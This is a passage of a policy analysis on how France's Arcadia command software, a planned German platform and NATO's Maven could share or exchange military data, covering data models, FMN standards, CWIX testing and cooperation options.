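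In 2002 the French and German governments agreed to exchange spy satellite images from France's optical Helios 2 satellites and Germany's SAR-Lupe radar satellites. Optical satellites take detailed pictures but need daylight and a clear sky, while radar works at night and through cloud. The exchange gave each country a kind of picture it could not take itself. Each owned and controlled its satellites, and neither had to build parts to the other's design. The cooperation has lasted, and in July the governments promised to intensify it for the next generation of reconnaissance satellites.

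This precedent supports exchanging data more than sharing Arcadia. The satellites complemented each other, whereas Arcadia and the German platform would do the same job, so neither country needs the other's software. Each would still benefit from the other's reports. A French drone may see a vehicle that German sensors miss, just as a German radar satellite could image a site that cloud hid from French satellites.

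### How far the comparison holds for software

Copying software costs almost nothing, so two countries can save a great deal by sharing it. Suppose the common core of a command system costs €1 billion to develop, and each country spends €200 million on its own additions. Two separate systems would cost €2.4 billion and a joint one €1.4 billion. The joint programme could overrun by about 70% before it cost as much as two separate ones. Sharing a fighter also saves design costs, but each air force still has to pay for every aircraft it buys.

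Software also makes it easier to satisfy different needs. A French requirement that an aircraft land on a carrier constrains the basic design for every partner, but if the French navy wants a carrier-planning application in Arcadia, the Bundeswehr can leave it out. The French argument that special requirements belong in a national version was hard to apply to an airframe but works well for software.

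Leaving a software programme is also easier, provided that the contract gives each country the source code and the right to change it. A country that leaves then keeps a working system, whereas one that quits a fighter programme may take drawings but has no aircraft. Leadership therefore matters less, because a partner that loses an argument can develop the software on its own. The two versions would slowly diverge, however, and each country would then pay for its own fixes.

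The data model is much harder to divide. Suppose German staffs record an air-defence battery as one object, while French staffs record each of its six launchers separately. After a strike on one launcher, the French map would show one launcher destroyed and five intact, while the German map would show a damaged battery. The software needs one common rule or a reliable way to translate between the two. Giving each country half the definitions would not help, because the same plans include air-defence units, aircraft and ships.

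The closest equivalent in FCAS was Item Zero, the common plan for how the parts would connect. Largely the same companies that were fighting over the aircraft led the work, and they never agreed on a plan. So even when engineers can divide a product neatly into layers, contractors can work well on their own layers and still fail to agree on the specification that connects them.

CSDS's *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, recommends modular cooperation, in which countries keep their own aircraft but share technologies such as engines or a digital cloud. It describes a digital backbone as perhaps Europe's biggest strategic opportunity. The experience of FCAS supports the advice to divide the work, but the French and German governments would have to agree on the data model themselves before companies started building. A neutral body could maintain the model,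 and neither Thales nor Helsing should be able to change it alone.

La Lettre reported that Thales plans to bid for every layer of Arcadia, which could recreate the fighter dispute. Like Dassault with the fighter, Thales would have the skill to build most of the system and little reason to give a German company a central task. However, Thales accepted Airbus Germany's lead on the combat cloud, which is a more hopeful precedent.

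The FCAS partners had to wait for one another, and one blocked part eventually stopped the rest. France can release a first version of Arcadia in 2027 without waiting for anyone, but French staffs will then have settled many of the definitions before Germany has its own system in service. Germany could end up like Spain's ITP Aero, which joined the engine project after Safran and MTU had arranged it. ITP Aero received the title of "main partner" and some parts to make, but no ownership stake or role in governing the venture.

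## Connecting separate national systems instead of sharing one

France and Germany can fight together using different command software. The German officials who warned against relying on Arcadia also accepted that their own platform would have to exchange data with it. For that to work, the two systems must match in their network connection, message format, definitions of terms, user identities and access rights, and classification rules. An error in any of these can hide a real target or create a false one.

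### One report, from a German drone to a French headquarters

Suppose a German drone spots a rocket launcher on a road at 10:00. The German system works out the launcher's position with a standard error of 20 m and sends a report to a French headquarters that has guns within range.

The report first has to cross from a German secret network to one the allies share. If jamming delays it for ten minutes and the launcher drives off at 36 km/h, the launcher has driven 6 km by the time the report arrives. French staff can allow for this only if their screen shows when the launcher was seen, not when the report arrived.

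The French software then has to find each item in the expected field. If the agreed format has no field for the standard error, the figure is lost and the French software has to assume one. Two systems can fail at this step even when they follow the same standard. Many land forces exchange data through specifications from the Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP), a multinational group of experts. The major versions are not directly compatible, according to Systematic, whose SitaWare software includes a bridge between them. A bridge can carry only information that both versions have fields for.

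A report in the right format can still be misread. Suppose the French software treats the 20 m as the distance within which the launcher lies with 95% probability, which is about two standard errors. It will then use a standard error of 10 m. This false precision, like a double-counted report, can put a second, nonexistent launcher on the French map.

Mismatched labels can cause the same problem. If German analysts mark the launcher as "suspect" and the French data model offers only "hostile" and "unknown", converting the label will either overstate the evidence or discard it.

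In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) measured how little such vocabularies overlap. They collected more than 60 public ones and ran a matching program on 1,653 pairs, finding no common term in 61% of them. Much of this lack of overlap is harmless, because the collection covers smart homes as well as armies. But even among the 15 vocabularies that deal with cyber security, the program found no match in 39 of 105 pairs. It may have missed some matches, so the true overlap could be larger.

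Next, a French officer may want to see the drone's picture, which is still on a German server. The server has to verify the officer's identity and check whether the officer's job justifies access. NATO's *User Applications* includes the standards OAuth and SAML, which also let people log in to one website with an account from another. With these, France can confirm the identity and role of its own officers, so Germany does not have to create accounts for them. The two armies still have to agree on roles. If the officer's role has no German equivalent, the server may block the picture while the launcher escapes, or give access to far more than the officer needs.

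The report also needs a label showing its secrecy level, the countries that may see it and any conditions on its use. NATO has one standard for writing the label and another for binding it to the data. If someone pastes the text into a new document without the label, the French system may forward it to a country that Germany meant to exclude. If the French software cannot read a German condition, it must either block the report or ignore the condition.

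Soldiers also have to agree on who acts. NATO's IT agency counts common training and procedures, as well as compatible software, as part of interoperability (NCIA, 2026). If French guns destroy the launcher and nobody reports it, a German battery may waste rockets on the wreck.

### 496 connections or 32 adapters

Suppose each of NATO's 32 members ran one command system and engineers connected every pair directly. They would need this many connections:

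$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

With a common standard, each country needs only one adapter to translate between its own system and the standard, so 32 members need 32 adapters. A 33rd member would need one more adapter, compared with 32 more connections if every system were linked directly. Most armies run several systems, which makes the difference larger. With three systems per country, linking every pair directly would take 4,560 connections, while a common standard would take 96 adapters.

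If only France and Germany had to exchange data, linking their systems directly would take less work than using a shared standard, because they would build one connection instead of an adapter for each system. A standard saves work once there are four or more systems to connect. Both countries passed that point long ago, because they also have to exchange data with NATO's headquarters and with the other armies on the eastern flank.

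A shared standard removes the need for fewer bridges when countries use different versions of it. If 16 of the 32 members had moved to a new version that was incompatible with the old one, 256 of the 496 pairs would need a bridge. A standard also covers only what its members have agreed on. If Germany and France wanted to exchange something new, such as an AI model's confidence that a vehicle is a launcher, they would have to wait for the next version or build a private link.

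### NATO's standards and the exercise in Poland

NATO's common standard is Federated Mission Networking (FMN), which covers procedures as well as technology. It builds on the network that allied forces used in Afghanistan, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking*. The alliance's governing council approved it in January 2015 (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023). NATO issues the standards in numbered versions called spirals. When an operation starts, its commander sets up a network from ready-made templates, and countries connect their own systems to it.

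Countries can take part at different levels. A country that provides a "Mission Network Element" brings its own infrastructure and enough of the essential services to work alone. One that provides an extension also brings its own infrastructure but may lack some of those services. A "hosted user" brings neither and works on another participant's equipment, which makes it about as dependent as a customer of a foreign cloud. Germany can avoid that position only if it has a working system of its own, built or bought.

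NATO cannot do much to enforce the standards. In its catalogue, NATO (2024) makes them mandatory for national systems that support NATO missions and recommends them for others. But a country can accept just part of a NATO standardisation agreement, or accept it with reservations. In its January 2026 digital strategy, NATO (2026) only advises and "strongly" encourages member countries to align their own activities with the strategy.

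Progress has been slow even inside NATO. The Spiral 5 entries in NATO's list are dated December 2022. Almost three years later, NCIA's *Market Survey* (2025) asked companies how to upgrade deployable NATO systems still below Spiral 5. The agency called non-compliance a shortfall that reduced NATO's ability to command the forces assigned to it. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke of NATO's Maven team told AFCEA that FMN had spent a decade making "incremental, really hard progress", while the Maven team reached its milestones in days or weeks.

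Countries test their connections each year at CWIX, the exercise in Poland where France tried out Arcadia in June. Engineers connect their systems, look for faults, repair them and try again. The host, NATO's Joint Force Training Centre, calls this method "try-fail-fix" in *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). In 2026 more than 4,000 people ran over 30,000 tests on more than 600 systems and other products. NRDC-GR, a Greek-led corps headquarters, sent 15 staff officers and specialists to check its systems against Spiral 5 (NRDC-GR, 2026).

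According to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), the receiving headquarters must be able to understand, trust and act on information as well as receive it. CWIX is therefore a good place to find errors like the misread 20 m. It is less useful for predicting what happens under attack, because the systems in 2026 were linked by 14 km of fibre-optic and copper cable, which is much harder to jam than radio. The organisers reported that some products worked as intended and others had integration problems, but gave no pass rates.

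The exercise could help the Franco-German study of a digital backbone. If NATO holds it in June again, the German prototype and the first field version of Arcadia should both be nearly ready. Engineers could send the same hundred reports in each direction between the two systems and publish how many arrived complete and how many the other side misread.

### Does Maven meet the standards?

Both armies also need to connect to NATO's Maven, but whether Maven follows FMN is disputed. According to Ruitenberg, General Justel said in June that Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements and that several NATO countries had raised questions about connecting to it. Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. It added that Maven had proved its compliance with two NATO data-security standards, which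 it called key building blocks of FMN. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesperson for NATO's operational headquarters, called Maven compatible and said it allows interoperability.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. A product can follow FMN's principles without meeting every technical requirement. It can also exchange data through custom connections to individual systems, which may be how Maven reaches some of the 15 systems it is linked to. The two security standards are probably those for writing labels and binding them to data. If so, they cover the classification rules but not the format or meaning of a report. Since Palantir was still seeking certification, Justel was right that Maven had not yet shown full compliance. But he gave no test results, and he claimed only that Arcadia's developers had designed it to comply, not that it had been shown to.

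In August, NATO announced that Maven was fully operational and had security clearance, but neither amounts to FMN certification. NATO did not report that certification at the time, and no public announcement of it appears to have followed by early December.

Maven may become a standard anyway. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that Maven was already active in nine member countries when NATO bought it. Lubecke now wants to offer NATO's Maven ontology to the rest of the alliance. If most members translated their data into it, they would get the benefit of using 32 adapters instead of 496 connections. But the French and German systems would then have to follow definitions developed within an American company's product. NATO could limit that dependence by publishing the ontology and letting member countries decide on changes.

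### What separate systems still cost

Adapters let two systems exchange data, but they do not remove the cost of building the second one. In the earlier example, a second core costs an extra €1 billion.

Separate systems also tend to split the training data for AI models. Suppose two armies each have 200 pictures of a rare Russian air-defence vehicle, and a reliable model needs 300. Neither could train one without the other's pictures. They could pool the pictures without sharing software, but both countries would have to label them by the same rules, and each government would have to share images that may be secret.

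Changes that affect both countries also take longer with separate systems. If a new type of Russian drone appears, the developers of a shared system can add it in one update. With two systems, the countries have to agree on how to define it, and each then has to program, test and install the change. If Germany updates its software every three months and France every six, the systems may be unable to exchange data on the new drone for half a year. One advantage of separate systems is that a faulty update would disable only one army's system.

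### Three ways to combine Arcadia and the German platform

In September, TNW listed three outcomes that were still possible. Arcadia could become part of a wider European system, French and German technology could run side by side, or each country could keep its own platform and connect it to its neighbours' platforms only to exchange data. The governments have not negotiated terms for any of these, so the table shows what each would probably involve.

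| Arrangement | Who leads | Who pays | Who can cut off whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia as one part of a European system | A joint body for the whole, the DGA for Arcadia | All participating states, perhaps with EU money | France could withdraw Arcadia's part, and other countries could withdraw theirs |
| French and German systems side by side on a common data layer | Each country for its own system, both for the common layer | Each for its own system, both for the common layer | Whoever hosts the common layer could block the other; each could stop supporting its own products |
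| National platforms that only exchange data | Each country | Each for its own platform and adapter | Either could stop sending reports, but neither could disable the other's software |

A European system would avoid the most duplicated work, but it would also require the most agreement, including on who leads, the question that ended the joint fighter project. Germany would be reasonably safe if another company could take over Arcadia's part at short notice. But if Arcadia supplied the data layer, nobody could replace it quickly, and Berlin's original objection would fully apply.

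Running the two systems side by side would let French staff use a German planning tool, or German staff a French image-recognition model, without converting the data each time. If one army's system failed, its staff could switch to the other's, provided they had trained on both. The common data layer is the weak point. If it ran only on servers in France, the French government could block German access within minutes. To prevent this, each country could keep a complete copy that works without the other's.

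Each government would have the most control if the platforms only exchanged data, and this arrangement is closest to what the German notes describe. FMN suits it because participants keep command of their own assets, a benefit that NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) lists in another factsheet. If France stopped sending reports, German commanders would lose sight of anything that only French sensors had detected, but their own map would keep working. The exchange of satellite images has involved the same kind of limited dependence since 2002.

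France and Germany could start by exchanging data and build a common layer later, though that would be much easier if they agreed on a data model before either system was widely used.

### The Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch lower house called in June for a European alternative to Palantir within two years, AFCEA noted. By November the Dutch military was meeting possible suppliers, according to The Jerusalem Post. The deadline falls in 2028, when Arcadia and the German platform should both be in service if they stay on schedule. The Dutch government expects to combine Dutch and other European products, so it is more likely to buy parts of a system than to adopt all of Arcadia or build a full rival. The Dutch army's three combat brigades work within German divisions, so the country has a strong reason to choose something that works well with the German platform.

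Britain is developing its own command system, so it is more likely to be a competitor. According to Justel, it is also discussing how to connect that system to Maven. It could still be a useful partner in defining shared terms, because the British government has already published a vocabulary for exchanging data, the Information Exchange Standard.

American defence and intelligence agencies are basing their vocabularies on a different foundation, the Basic Formal Ontology. Dilworth and colleagues write that the two foundations are compatible in principle but have not yet been completely and formally aligned. If the British command system used the British standard and a partner's system used the American foundation, engineers would have to finish that alignment before the two systems could reliably exchange complex reports. With Maven and the French, German, Dutch and British systems all in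 service, engineers would need to build either ten direct connections, one for each pair of systems, or five adapters, one for each system.
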